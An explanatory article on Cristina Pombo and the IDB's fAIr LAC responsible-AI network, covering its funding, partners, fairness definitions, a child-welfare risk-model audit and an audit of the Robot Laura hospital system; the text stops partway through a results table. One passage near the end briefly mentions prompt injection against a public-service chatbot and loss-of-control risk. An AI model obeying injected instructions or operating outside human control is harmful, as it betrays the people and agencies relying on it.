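# Cristina Pombo and fAIr LAC: responsible AI in Latin American social services

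## Cristina Pombo and the founding of fAIr LAC

Cristina Pombo is a Colombian economist who led work on responsible artificial intelligence (AI) at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to and advises governments in Latin America and the Caribbean (LAC). She coordinated fAIr LAC, a network of governments, companies, universities and civil-society groups that the bank created in 2019 to promote responsible use of AI in the region. In November 2023, the IDB and IDB Lab, its innovation and venture arm, announced an expanded phase called fAIr LAC+ (Jamaica Observer, *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC*, 2023).

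The initiative grew out of the bank's Social Sector Department, which works on education, health, social protection, labour markets, gender, diversity and migration. In these fields, governments make decisions about individuals, such as which pupil needs help to stay in school, who qualifies for a benefit and which patient a doctor should see first. Software that predicts or recommends can inform these decisions, and its mistakes affect people who depend on the service.

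### Pombo's career

Pombo came to AI from development policy. *Cristina Pombo*, an undated SID-US profile, lists among her earlier jobs adviser to the chief executive of Colombia's National Federation of Coffee Growers, strategic development specialist at the IDB, and adviser to the bank's vice president for countries. When the profile was written, she was working on innovation within the bank and with outsiders.

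By 2021 she was principal adviser in the Social Sector Department and head of its digital and data cluster, according to *Cristina Pombo Rivera*, a conference speaker page from Big Data Forum. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles fAIr LAC adopted, gives her title as "Principal Advisor and Digital Lead" in an undated profile, *Cristina Pombo*. She advised the department's manager and division chiefs on operations and digital strategy, and led projects including fAIr LAC. She also belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and to the advisory board of an AI institute at Northeastern University in the United States.

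Pombo's profiles differ on her degrees. SID-US lists a bachelor's degree in economics from the Universidad del Rosario in Colombia and a master's in applied economics from Johns Hopkins. Her author page on the IDB blog, which carries her *Tres puntos sobre sesgos en la tecnología*, says she has a doctorate in economics but names no university. Its opening sentence nearly matches that of her OECD profile, except that it has "a Ph.D. in Economics" in place of "an economist". The doctorate therefore seems more likely to be an editing error than a degree SID-US omitted. The OECD and IDB pages both list training in digital government at the Harvard Kennedy School and in data ethics at the University of Michigan.

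### Money and motives

fAIr LAC began small. On 24 April 2019 the bank approved a technical cooperation project, which pays for advice and studies, worth about $0.53 million. According to Early Warning System's *Fair LAC*, an entry in a database that helps communities follow development-bank projects, the aim was to build skills at the IDB itself, starting with the Social Sector Department, in support of "the ethical and widespread use of AI" in social services. The bank also used the project to commission a handbook for public agencies, the IDB's *Manual de IA responsable*.

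The founding document of fAIr LAC, a technical note of January 2020 by Cabrol, González and colleagues, has different titles in Spanish and English. The Spanish title, *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, refers to "ethical and responsible adoption", while the English title refers to "responsible and widespread adoption". fAIr LAC therefore had two jobs from the start, to spread AI and to keep it in check. These can conflict, because a review that finds a system unnecessary also means one fewer system in use.

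Pombo wrote the note with Marcelo Cabrol, Natalia González Alarcón and Roberto Sánchez Ávalos. She is listed third on the Spanish cover but first in the bank's catalogue entry for the English version, *fAIr LAC* (2020). Neither order shows who wrote which part, so the note counts as joint work. It draws on a 2019 guide to interoperability (the ability of separate social-service databases to exchange information), which she wrote with four other co-authors.

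Pombo gave her own reasons for fAIr LAC a few months later in *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America and the Caribbean* (2020), a short article for the OECD. She argued that AI could help with the region's most stubborn social problems but seemed on course to widen inequality. She also feared that Latin America would miss out on the gains. Like the technical note, she cited a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, and mistakenly gave Latin America's share as 5.4%. That figure is the expected rise in Latin America's own GDP, just as the 26% and 14.5% she quoted for China and North America are the expected rises in theirs. Latin America's share of the total was smaller, about $0.5 trillion or 3%, which somewhat strengthens her concern about falling behind.

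Cabrol and colleagues identified the region's weak points using the 2019 Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). Latin America had no coherent policy approach and no settled ethical standards, although Mexico, Colombia, Uruguay and Argentina were then drafting policies or strategies. Governments had little in-house expertise, and the region had not yet brought public and private money and academic talent together in centres of AI development. The design of fAIr LAC follows this diagnosis fairly closely.

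### Partners and advisers

The IDB launched fAIr LAC with partners that included some of the largest sellers of AI. In *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative to promote the ethical use*, an article on the Spanish telecoms company's own site, Dutra-Borges de Almeida named C Minds as the main partner, alongside Microsoft, Google, Telefónica and the IDRC. C Minds is a Mexican organisation that works on technology for social purposes. The local partners included AGESIC (Uruguay's digital government agency), Facebook, the consultancy NTT/Everis and the Tecnológico de Monterrey, a Mexican university.

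Telefónica, which had published its own AI principles in October 2018, was open about wanting influence. Dutra-Borges de Almeida described the IDB project as a platform from which to "influence the definition of ethical standards of AI in Latin America". Including industry meant that firms with a commercial interest in the rules took part in discussing them. It is legitimate for a company to want that influence, and without industry the network would have known less about how firms build these systems.

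A consultative group of experts provided some counterweight by advising on the initiative's plans. The technical note thanks sixteen of them by name, including the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the algorithm auditor Gemma Galdon Clavell, the digital-rights campaigner Joana Varón, the human-rights lawyer Renata Ávila, and Constanza Gómez-Mont, who would soon be the first-named author of fAIr LAC's survey of the region. The group was meant to draw on academia, government, civil society, industry and start-ups, and to bring Latin American conditions into a debate that was mostly happening elsewhere. Its members also joined other specialists in the working sessions that produced the note's list of risks, which range from biased data to unclear legal liability. Their role was advisory, and nothing in the note gives them a veto over pilots or a vote on funding.

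### The OECD AI Principles

fAIr LAC did not write its own code of ethics. In her OECD article Pombo explained that the field rested on "vague or undefined ethical principles", and that the network had therefore taken over the OECD's. The OECD countries had adopted these in May 2019, together with six non-members, and the G20 followed in June.

Under the five principles, AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, equality and fairness. It should be transparent and explainable, so that people harmed by a system can understand the main factors behind the result and contest it. It should be robust, secure and safe throughout its life, with records of data, processes and decisions for tracing what happened. The people and organisations that build or run it should be accountable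 for making sure it works properly.

The third principle is probably the most demanding for a social service. A family that loses a benefit would need to know that software played a part, which facts about the family counted, and where to appeal. The principle does not specify who must provide any of this or how. Cabrol and colleagues listed six countries in the region that had adopted the principles (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru) but judged that specific measures to apply them were only beginning. The list should also have included Chile, an OECD member since 2010. They planned to start from the difficulties agencies face when they try to put a principle into practice, and to develop methods from there.

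The network also adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system as a computer system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers programs that reject applicants automatically and programs that only rank them for a caseworker, because a ranking can shape the result even when a person signs the decision. Programs that inform a person's decision in this way are called decision-support systems, and they matter most in fAIr LAC's later work. Within this definition, the network chose to concentrate on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by people.

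### Three lines of work

The first line of work in the technical note was a diverse network, which covered the consultative group, alliances with other institutions, public communication, and an observatory of AI projects in the region. The note justified the communication campaign on the grounds that Latin America was unlikely to become a leader in creating AI any time soon but would probably use it everywhere, so officials and citizens needed to understand the technology.

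The second was building capacity for responsible adoption, mostly through practice. The bank would support experiments and pilot projects with advice, finance and mentors, and would favour projects that other places could copy and expand. It also proposed training materials, guides, and incentives for officials and companies, such as recognition or access to funding. Anyone copying a project would have to adapt it to their own country, city or municipality, because a model that works in one city can fail in another.

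Quality and risk mitigation made up the third, and here the note is at its most concrete. It sets out four kinds of instrument, which differ mainly in how much force they carry:

- self-regulation, in which a company or agency checks its own work against guides and checklists;
- standards, which an independent body can certify;
- regulatory sandboxes, in which a government tries out rules on a limited scale before it adopts them;
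- binding law, with clear consequences for anyone who breaks it.

fAIr LAC would begin at the weak end. Cabrol and colleagues reasoned that industry moves faster than legislators, so voluntary checks could start at once and show which rules were workable. They conceded that companies may have incentives that run against the general welfare, and they wanted official standards and regulation to follow. It is a sensible order if the later steps do follow. If they stall, the region is left with questionnaires that organisations fill in about themselves. The first product they had in mind was exactly that, an ethical self-assessment that any company could use.

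### The hubs

fAIr LAC was a regional network run from Washington, and the note proposed that it work through hubs, each a local partnership in one country or state. Each hub was to bring public and private bodies together, improve local data, encourage demand for AI, and take projects from first idea to use. The hubs and the regional team would share lessons with each other. The note also called for the hubs to keep national approaches compatible, on the grounds that inconsistent rules would hold back AI in the region.

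fAIr LAC began its pilots in Jalisco, a state in western Mexico. The first used AI for early detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that Dutra-Borges de Almeida called the leading cause of blindness in Mexico. On 5 September 2019 the IDB approved *Efficient Social Services for Vulnerable Populations in Jalisco through Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, at a total cost of $2.9 million, more than five times the founding grant for the regional initiative. Later regional pilots received much less. The IDB's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative*, approved in April 2023, came to $150,000.

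Accounts of the other hubs differ. According to the technical note, fAIr LAC already had three hubs in December 2019, in Jalisco, Uruguay and Costa Rica. But Costa Rica presented its hub on 29 September 2021, and CINDE, the national investment promotion agency, counted it as the fourth, after Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay, in *Costa Rica will promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2021). The most likely explanation is that the bank had chosen Costa Rica by the end of 2019 but the hub didn't open publicly until almost two years later, after Colombia had joined. If so, the note's three hubs included one that had been agreed on but not yet opened. The IDB's later, undated web page, *fAIr LAC Costa Rica*, lists the same four places.

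In Costa Rica, fAIr LAC's partners included the science and education ministries, the social security fund that provides public health care, the state register of benefit recipients, several academic bodies, Microsoft and Intel. CINDE listed itself as the representative of civil society, an odd role for an agency that works to attract foreign companies. It also convened the advisory council, which met monthly and had no patients' association or digital-rights group among its listed members. At the launch, President Carlos Alvarado spoke about ethical technology, as well as small firms, foreign investment and jobs for young people.

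### The twelve-country report and the observatory

fAIr LAC's first broad survey of the region appeared in 2020: Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2020). It combines a regional overview with short profiles of twelve countries. Its purpose was to document progress in AI for the common good and to spread knowledge of relevant uses, with the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals as the frame.

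Constanza Gómez Mont, Claudia May Del Pozo, Cristina Martínez Pinto and Ana Victoria Martín del Campo Alcocer wrote the survey; Pombo was not an author. Gupta, Ganapini and Sweidan (2021) identified Del Pozo as director of a laboratory at C Minds, which, according to the survey's abstract, helped the IDB design fAIr LAC. The survey therefore comes from people with a stake in the initiative. That does not make its country profiles wrong, but it is a reason to look elsewhere for a judgement on fAIr LAC itself.

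The observatory was to do the same job continuously. Cabrol and colleagues planned an online platform describing each use of AI in social services by governments, companies, universities and civil-society groups, whether or not the IDB had paid for it. By June 2020 Pombo was presenting the observatory as part of fAIr LAC, set up to map who was using AI in the region and for what. A public list is useful because citizens can hardly question a system they have never heard of. The plan in the technical note, however, was for readers to find successful cases and good practices to copy. An official deciding whether to buy a system would also want to know which projects other agencies had abandoned, and why.

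## What Pombo says AI can do and harm in social services

Pombo's case for AI starts from needs that public services in Latin America fail to meet. In *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America* she wrote that 64 million people in the region had been diagnosed with diabetes and that 35% of them had never seen an ophthalmologist, which comes to about 22 million people. She also wrote that more than 22% of students aged 18 to 24 dropped out before finishing secondary school. Specialist attention is scarce in both cases. Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, so a program that sorts photographs of the eye could help decide who sees a specialist first. A program that estimates each pupil's risk of dropping out could help a school identify those at risk while there is still time to help them.

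In the technical note, Cabrol, Pombo and colleagues made a similar case for public employment services, arguing that AI could match job seekers to vacancies and supply labour-market information to recruiters and training centres. Later experience is mixed. In *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, Mantilla and Camacho (2026) reviewed two such systems for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation. Paraguay's EmpleaPY portal, which had technical cooperation from the IDB, registered about 64,000 people and handled some 16,100 job referrals in its first six months, but the labour ministry launched it without first analysing privacy risks. In Brazil, workers could not contest the profiles that the national employment system assigned to them.

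In April 2023, Pombo told the technology site Gadgerss (2023) that AI could also detect disease earlier in medical scans and adapt teaching to each pupil. She was wary of announcing a new era because AI still had problems with accuracy and reliability. She preferred to describe jobs as "affected" rather than replaced, and expected lawyers who work with AI to replace those who don't. She also listed predicting and preventing crime among AI's uses without any caveat, which is odd given what she had written about race and facial recognition three years earlier.

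### Inequality and the mirror

Pombo's recurring worry is that AI will widen inequality. In 2020 she asked how to make sure that AI benefits everyone and not only a few. In the 2023 interview she warned that, without great care, it could harm the disadvantaged, enrich the powerful and widen the gap between them. She also called AI "a mirror" that would reflect the best and the worst of us.

She named five risks for health and education:

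- Bias: software that learns from biased records can give some patients worse care, or some pupils unfair marks.
- Privacy: training takes large amounts of data about patients and pupils, which others could exploit.
- Opacity: doctors may be unable to see how a program reached a diagnosis.
- Jobs: automation can cost people their work.
- Dependence: pupils may lean on the technology instead of learning to think critically.

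Her list of risks in *Los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial y algunas soluciones*, an undated post on the IDB blog that cites a 2022 report, is aimed more at officials. It includes leaks of personal data, surveillance and manipulation by governments or companies, and the under-representation of some groups. She worried most about echo chambers when policymakers were inside them. She also warned against having information about a social problem without a plan for acting on it. Pombo thought developers and users could anticipate and reduce such risks by agreeing on clear protocols for each stage of a system's life, and the post presents fAIr LAC's tools for doing so.

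She was less confident in *Tres puntos sobre sesgos en la tecnología*, a July 2020 post on the IDB blog. Google had advertised its Pixel 4 phone with a video of a Black woman unlocking it in a dark room. Facial recognition fails especially often on Black people, and Pombo took the advertisement as a sign that Google might have fixed this. She attributed the failures to training data with too few Black women's faces, which she blamed on engineers who hadn't thought to include them. She wrote that companies collecting the missing faces would have to be clear about what they were collecting, how, with what consent and at what price, because others had too often used minorities to perfect new techniques.

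Pombo wrote that two weeks earlier she would have ended the post with a call for ethical technology. Then she read a column in *Nature* by the Stanford researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who wanted people to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is fair. Kalluri proposed that the people AI is most likely to harm, including women, Indigenous people and people with disabilities, help design it. Pombo invited readers to suggest how to do this in Latin America. Including these groups in design is a more demanding standard than consulting experts, which is what fAIr LAC did.

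The column also shows a weakness in comparing AI to a mirror, which has no designer. Somebody chooses what an AI system predicts, which records it uses and what happens to the people it selects.

### Eight families of challenges

The technical note has a fuller account of what can go wrong. Cabrol and colleagues grouped the challenges into eight families.

| Family | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Digital transformation and skills | Fragmented or missing data, especially from poor rural areas; too few trained people |
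| Policy understanding | Whether AI is necessary and proportionate; whether the agency has the right problem and the right response |
| Infrastructure and security | Leaks and attacks, such as the 2016 exposure of Mexico's electoral roll, with data on about 94 million people |
| Data | Past discrimination; groups with too few records |
| Technical development | Testing a model on the data it learned from; letting it go out of date; fitting it too closely or too loosely to its training data |
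| Use | Biased outputs; unequal outcomes |
| Accountability | The limits of privacy; legal liability; explaining results |
| Systemic impact | How officials treat recommendations; effects on jobs; data monopolies |

The table's last row shows a problem with a popular safeguard, leaving the final decision to a person. Cabrol and colleagues cited research by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, which found that some public servants ignored a program's recommendations, while others relied on common sense that was itself biased. Cabrol and colleagues still suggested using AI only as support where the stakes are high.

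### Whether to use AI at all

An agency has to ask whether it needs an AI system before it asks whether the system is fair. Cabrol and colleagues borrowed the term "technological solutionism" from the writer Evgeny Morozov for the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself. They wanted agencies to test whether AI is necessary and proportionate each time they consider using it, taking into account the risk to people's rights, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. They accepted that AI would be of little use or unsuitable for some social problems. They set no threshold at which an agency should give up the idea, so the result depends heavily on who applies the test.

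They added that even a necessary system that works can be risky if the policy behind it is wrong. A prediction only provides information, and officials still have to design the help.

The education ministry of the Mexican state of Guanajuato developed a system to predict dropout from lower-secondary schools, with technical assistance from the World Bank. Education is one of Pombo's main examples, and she promoted this use of AI, but the system was not one of her own projects. *SATPE* (Ricaurte and Nájera, 2024) describes a machine-learning model that estimates each pupil's percentage risk of leaving from 16 variables, drawn from sources such as school records and a survey of learning. The system then rates each pupil red for the highest risk, yellow for some risk or green for none. Schools receive the list of ratings and a framework for acting on it. The ministry began with 671 schools, some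 of them as a comparison group, and extended the system to all 1,342 in the 2023–24 school year.

Ricaurte and Nájera concluded that the system had made school staff more aware of dropout but had not helped to reduce it, and Mantilla and Camacho repeated this in March 2026. The evidence is fairly thin, consisting of documents, freedom-of-information requests and three interviews with people who helped develop or run the system. The comparison schools would have allowed a proper test of whether fewer pupils left, but Ricaurte and Nájera give no figures from such a comparison. Their finding is better read as a lack of evidence that the system reduces dropout than as proof that it has no effect on it.

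Guanajuato had an action plan, so it avoided the mistake Pombo warned about in her post on risks. The harder question is whether the plan addressed the reasons pupils leave. A red light can alert a teacher to a pupil who is about to leave for work, but it doesn't replace the wages the pupil would earn. Critics of the wider education programme said it neglected poverty, family violence and mental health.

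The ministry also treated its existing privacy notice to parents as sufficient. The notice described operational and statistical uses of the data in general terms and did not specifically cover dropout prediction. Mantilla and Camacho objected that it offered no explicit safeguards against discriminatory or secondary uses. This looks like a proportionality question that the ministry should have settled before launching a system that labels children.

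### Bias that enters through data

Cabrol and colleagues described two ways data can make a system unfair before anyone uses it. One is by reflecting past discrimination. In 2015 Amazon experimented with a recruitment program that learned from ten years of applications, each labeled as accepted or rejected. Because the technology industry had mostly hired men, the program consistently recommended a larger proportion of men.

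The other is imbalance, where a dataset has too few examples of some groups. A model can then be accurate for the population as a whole but inaccurate for a minority. The note gives the example of a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which commercial face-analysis software had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. This study was the evidence behind the complaint in Pombo's Pixel post, although it tested how well the software identified a person's gender, not whether the software could unlock a phone.

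If a dataset has too few cases from one group, developers can rebalance it by sampling more of them, as the note suggests. That does little for Amazon's problem, because more records of rejected women would reinforce the same bias. Someone has to check whether the 1s and 0s in those records are themselves biased.

### Biased outputs and unequal outcomes

An output is what the software produces, such as a score or a recommendation, while an outcome is what happens to people once an agency uses it. Cabrol and colleagues described an output as unfairly biased when a system makes systematic errors that treat a group or individual unfairly. Outcomes can be unequal even without such errors, because using software that is right about everyone can still place a heavier burden on some groups. fAIr LAC's *Glossary* (2022) allows for this with a category of bias that arises after the algorithm, from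 the way it interacts with other processes.

Brazil's emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic reached 67.8 million people, whom a state company selected automatically by comparing government databases. Applicants also had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means. According to Mantilla and Camacho, that requirement did not account for poor mobile access in some Indigenous and quilombola communities (quilombolas descend from people who escaped slavery). Correcting the eligibility calculation would not have helped a family with no signal. People whom the system excluded could not appeal to the agency and had to go to court, although the OECD's transparency principle suggests they should have been able to appeal.

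Even for outputs, "fair" has several meanings. The note defines three:

- *Demographic parity* means that each group receives a favourable result at the same rate.
- *Equal opportunity* means that equally qualified people have the same chance of a favourable result, whatever their group.
- *Counterfactual fairness* means that the result stays the same if one changes a person's protected attribute, such as race or gender.

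A hypothetical case shows how the first two conflict. A ministry has 40 scholarships, which only qualified pupils can win. It receives 100 applications from urban pupils, 60 of them qualified, and 100 from rural pupils, 20 of them qualified.

| Rule | Urban awards | Rural awards | Success rate, all applicants | Success rate, qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 30 | 10 | 30% urban, 10% rural | 50% urban, 50% rural |
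| Demographic parity | 20 | 20 | 20% urban, 20% rural | 33% urban, 100% rural |

Equal opportunity requires three urban awards for every rural one, because there are three times as many qualified urban pupils, while demographic parity requires equal numbers, because the two groups of applicants are the same size. The ministry could satisfy both criteria only by giving some of the 40 scholarships to unqualified pupils while turning qualified ones away.

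Which rule is better depends partly on why so few rural pupils qualify. If their schools are worse, equal opportunity carries that disadvantage into the scholarships. Demographic parity offsets it but lowers qualified urban pupils' chance of a scholarship from a half to a third. Cabrol and colleagues did not choose between the two rules. They argued that ideas of justice vary between societies, that a society may decide to favour a group for a time to make up for past discrimination, and that each use of AI needs an open discussion of what fairness means in that case.

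The IDB's later post *Responsible AI* (2026), which is not credited to Pombo, is more specific. It suggests setting limits in advance, for example that approval rates for a benefit should not differ by more than five percentage points between groups. Such a limit is easy to check, but it favours demographic parity, so the equal-opportunity split above, with its 20-point gap, would fail.

Cabrol and colleagues mentioned a fourth idea, leaving protected attributes out of the model, only in a footnote. They thought it had many problems because it gives no way to evaluate the result, and the example of a child-welfare system supported their view.

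### A child-welfare model under audit

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) provides the most detailed test of these warnings in social protection. It describes an audit that Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020 on a national system in Latin America for finding children at risk. The system had data on 3.9 million children and used 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Each month it produced priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with suggested alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores. The paper doesn't name the country or the institution that commissioned the audit.

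The developers had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 out of 1. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was a case above a randomly chosen child who was not. The model found 73% of cases at the cut-off where it issues alerts, a share that the area under the curve does not measure.

The event it predicted was also rare, affecting roughly 3 in every 1,000 children. Among one million children, that is about 3,000 cases. Flagging the 5% of children at highest predicted risk produces 50,000 alerts. At a 73% detection rate, those alerts include about 2,190 of the cases and miss about 810. The other 47,810 alerts, almost 96%, are for children who are not cases, so a caseworker would go through about 23 alerts for each case found.

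On these numbers, the model does better than picking 50,000 children at random, which would find only about 150 cases. But a caseworker who hears "0.94" may unwisely assume that a child without an alert is safe and that a child with one is probably in danger.

The definition of a case is more troubling still. Officials described the system as finding children whose rights were at risk, but the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the developers had compared five possible targets and chosen this one because the model could predict it best. The model therefore reflects the agency's past caseload, and many children suffer serious harm without ever entering such a programme, sometimes because the agency never hears of them. A family can also need help without needing separation, so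 some of the 47,810 alerts might still be useful.

The developers left Indigenous status out of the model, but it still predicted higher risk for Indigenous children than for others. Other variables can carry much of the same information, and the omission mainly made the gap harder to monitor. The model rated citizen children as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, probably in part because many migrant children lacked a national identity number and were poorly represented in the records. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. Eticas concluded that the system worked as a poverty detector, as it had feared from the start.

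The auditors had a published opinion before they began, and Galdon Clavell had also advised fAIr LAC. Outsiders cannot check the analysis, because the commissioning institutions never released the report that Eticas delivered in March 2020. The central figures are still specific, and the gap between 0.94 and 73% does not depend on anyone's view of the system. Bias in the data, missing groups and the limits of removing an attribute all appear in the case much as the technical note had described them. The paper's recommendations would repair the model and explain it better to its users, but they would not settle the note's earlier question of whether a state should score children this way at all.

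### The view from 2020

In her 2020 article, Pombo rejected the idea that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, citing a Stanford study that was almost certainly the university's 2016 report on AI and life in 2030. The technical note described all existing AI as narrow, meaning that each system specialised in a single task. According to the note, most experts thought general AI was many years away or would never arrive.

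That was a common view at the time, and it suited the systems fAIr LAC expected to deal with. Since then, developers have built general-purpose models that write, program, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Public services have begun to use chatbots built on these models, and these chatbots have faults the eight families do not cover. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that the developers of one farming-advice service in Kenya and India had no structured defences against prompt injection, in which someone slips in instructions that override the software's own.

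The government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, also includes loss of control among the larger risks of general-purpose AI, meaning that systems would operate outside anyone's control. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that governments have founded safety institutes to study the most advanced models but given them no mandate to examine the systems already scoring people for public services.

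## The fAIr LAC tools and the audit of a hospital system

fAIr LAC offers a free toolkit for teams that build or buy such systems, called "fAIr LAC a la mano" in Spanish and "fAIr LAC in a box" in English. Pombo presented it in her IDB post on the risks of AI. It has five tools: an ethical self-assessment for public agencies, another for start-ups, a manual for the official in charge of an AI project, a data science manual for the technical team, and a guide to algorithmic audits. An online course is also available for officials who are using AI on a policy problem for the first time.

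Pombo co-wrote the project manual, *Responsible use of AI for public policy* (2021), with María Hermosilla, Natalia González Alarcón, Roberto Sánchez Ávalos, Gabriela Denis and Claudio Aracena. The English version followed in June 2022. Matías Aránguiz Villagrán, a law and technology professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, wrote the audit guide, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (2022), and thanked Pombo for her comments. The data science manual, the IDB's *Manual IA Responsable*, has code examples in the statistical programming language R and templates for data and model profiles, which help an auditor reconstruct what the developers did.

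### The self-assessments

fAIr LAC describes the public-sector self-assessment as a questionnaire for identifying red flags. A team can use it from the start of a project, and it covers ethical risks in both design and development.

fAIr LAC developed the start-up version through IDB Lab. According to the IDB's *Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem* (2021), its questions fall under six headings: design, governance and security, human involvement, data and algorithms, the people and organisations concerned, and communications. They come in three levels, from ventures that are still an idea to established small firms. The guide also gives funders and accelerators (programmes that train and invest in start-ups) a share of the responsibility.

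A team that answers the questions learns where its weak points are and what it might do about them. Neither fAIr LAC nor Pombo mentions anyone outside the team reading the answers, or a public register of them. The questions are a useful reminder for careful teams, but a team can also answer carelessly and give itself a clean result.

### The project manual, stage by stage

The manual's annexes include fAIr LAC's *Lista de verificación para el director del proyecto*, a checklist for the official in charge. Before anyone builds a model, the director first defines the policy problem in words an outsider can understand, counts the people it affects and estimates its effect on the budget. The director also talks to the staff who deal with the problem now, asks other agencies what went wrong when they tried AI, and gets a commitment from the institution's leaders.

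At the data stage, the director explains to the technical team how the agency collected its records and checks that the target variable, which the model will predict, is useful. The child-welfare system needed this check because its developers had picked the target their model could predict best. The director also decides whether to fill in missing values or drop variables, and records the advantages and disadvantages of each choice.

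When the team has candidate models, the director judges them on equity as well as efficiency and chooses one that the agency has the money and staff to run. Once the system is in use, officials need training, a user manual and a way to report problems. People need a simple procedure for correcting errors that affect them. Monitoring should be automatic or at least periodic. The last stage is accountability, which means explaining the system in plain language, reporting regularly on its effects and answering individuals who ask about their own results.

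At every stage, the director confirms that the technical team has finished its own checklist. The list is sensible and has boxes for adjusting the problem, the goals and the plan, but it has none for dropping the project.

### Filling in the worksheet

Another annex, fAIr LAC's *Ficha de diseño y factibilidad de proyecto*, is a ten-part worksheet for designing a project and deciding whether it is feasible. The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy developed the original. GobLab, the public innovation laboratory of Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, later updated it with Carnegie Mellon University and the Tecnológico de Monterrey. Its most useful rule is that the goal must be a measurable improvement in the problem, never a predictive model.

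A fAIr LAC pilot in Uruguayan schools addressed a problem that suits the form well. According to fAIr LAC, 13.4% of pupils repeated first grade and 6.9% repeated second, and by sixth grade 29% were over-age. These figures are a baseline for measuring any effect of the pilot. Another pilot, at Colombia's Department for Social Prosperity, was a system for verifying documents.

Robot Laura, which predicts when hospital patients in Brazil will deteriorate, is documented well enough to fill in the whole form. A Brazilian company developed the system, which had been running since 2016, before fAIr LAC existed. The company was an ally of the network, not one of its pilots. The answers below come from the IDB's published audit of the system, *Robô Laura* (2021).

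| Part of the worksheet | Robot Laura |
|---|---|
| Project and organisation | Robot Laura, run by the company of the same name in about 40 hospitals and clinics |
| Problem | Staff cannot watch every patient at once, although vital signs often change before a patient gets worse |
| Feasibility | Each hospital needs usable patient data and a protocol for treating patients at risk |
| Goal | Fewer deaths and lower hospital costs |
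| Actions | Staff reassess "red" patients every hour and "yellow" patients every three hours, unless the hospital sets other intervals |
| Data | Five sets of vital signs over 24 hours, plus sex, age, room, hospital sector and length of stay |
| Analysis | A machine-learning model that predicts death in hospital, trained on about 121,000 stays in six hospitals |
| Ethics and law | A bed number stands in for the patient's name; 15 of the 40 hospitals have ethics committees |
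| Team | Hospital directors, doctors and nurses, with the company's technical and clinical staff |

The team also uses the worksheet to describe how it will validate the model. In a 2020 study of the six hospitals, the best model ranked patients by risk much better than a standard early-warning score, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.961 against 0.697. Ranking patients accurately doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, which is the goal.

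The closest thing to a measured result is a 2018 study of 60 patients with infection or sepsis, treated before or after a private hospital in Curitiba installed Laura. The average time to attend to patients fell from 305 to 280 minutes. The time from the first sign of infection to an antibiotic prescription did not change significantly. Laura itself calculated the attendance time from entries in patients' records, so the fall may partly reflect faster record-keeping. The study also had no control group, and neither figure measures deaths.

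### When to audit

Aránguiz Villagrán advised agencies to include the right to any number of audits in the purchase contract and to require access to the source code. The best time for a first audit is at the end of a small pilot, before a mistake can affect a whole country. Audits should then be periodic, because both the system and its surroundings change. If a system is risky enough, the agency should consider not using it.

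He allowed some audits to remain confidential, for example where publication would endanger beneficiaries or stop a service from working, but said evidence that a system discriminates should be public so that people can defend themselves. The IDB published the Laura audit in full, unlike the institutions behind the child-welfare audit. But by the guide's standard the Laura audit came late, because the system had already processed more than 8.6 million patient visits.

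### What Eticas examined

Eticas audited version 1.0 of Laura, which dates from 2017. Emma López and Mariano Martín Zamorano did the research, with advice from the computer scientist Carlos Castillo. They reviewed earlier studies, examined how the company handled personal data, and compared the system's predictions with what happened to patients.

The company supplied 2,874 patient records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. Each record included the patient's sex, age and hospital sector, Laura's score and prediction, and whether the patient left hospital alive or died. Eticas excluded seven patients aged 16 or 17, too few to analyse. The records had no information on race or income, so Eticas couldn't test for the racial bias that its literature review describes in a similar health system.

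The evidence on how staff used Laura is weaker. The report cites two interviews, both from March 2021, with the company's technical team and its managers, and the pandemic limited fieldwork. Eticas relied partly on a 2020 study of nurses and informal surveys by the company to conclude that users accepted the system well, but the company said that doctors generally did not interact with the display regularly.

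### What the numbers show

In the table, "flagged" means that Laura predicted death. An alert "proved right" if the patient died, and a death was "missed" if Laura had not flagged the patient.

| Group | Died | Flagged | Alerts that proved right | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 17.4% | 31.2% | 53.1% (223 of 420) | 5.1% (12 of 235) |
| All women | 12.3% | 26.2% | 44.0% (175 of 398) | 5.9% (11 of 186) |
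| Men 18–39 | 14.0% | 19.6% | 67.9% (19 of 28) | 5.0% (1 of 20) |
| Women 18–39 | 5.5% | 12.9% | 39.3% (11 of 28) | 8.3% (1 of 12) |
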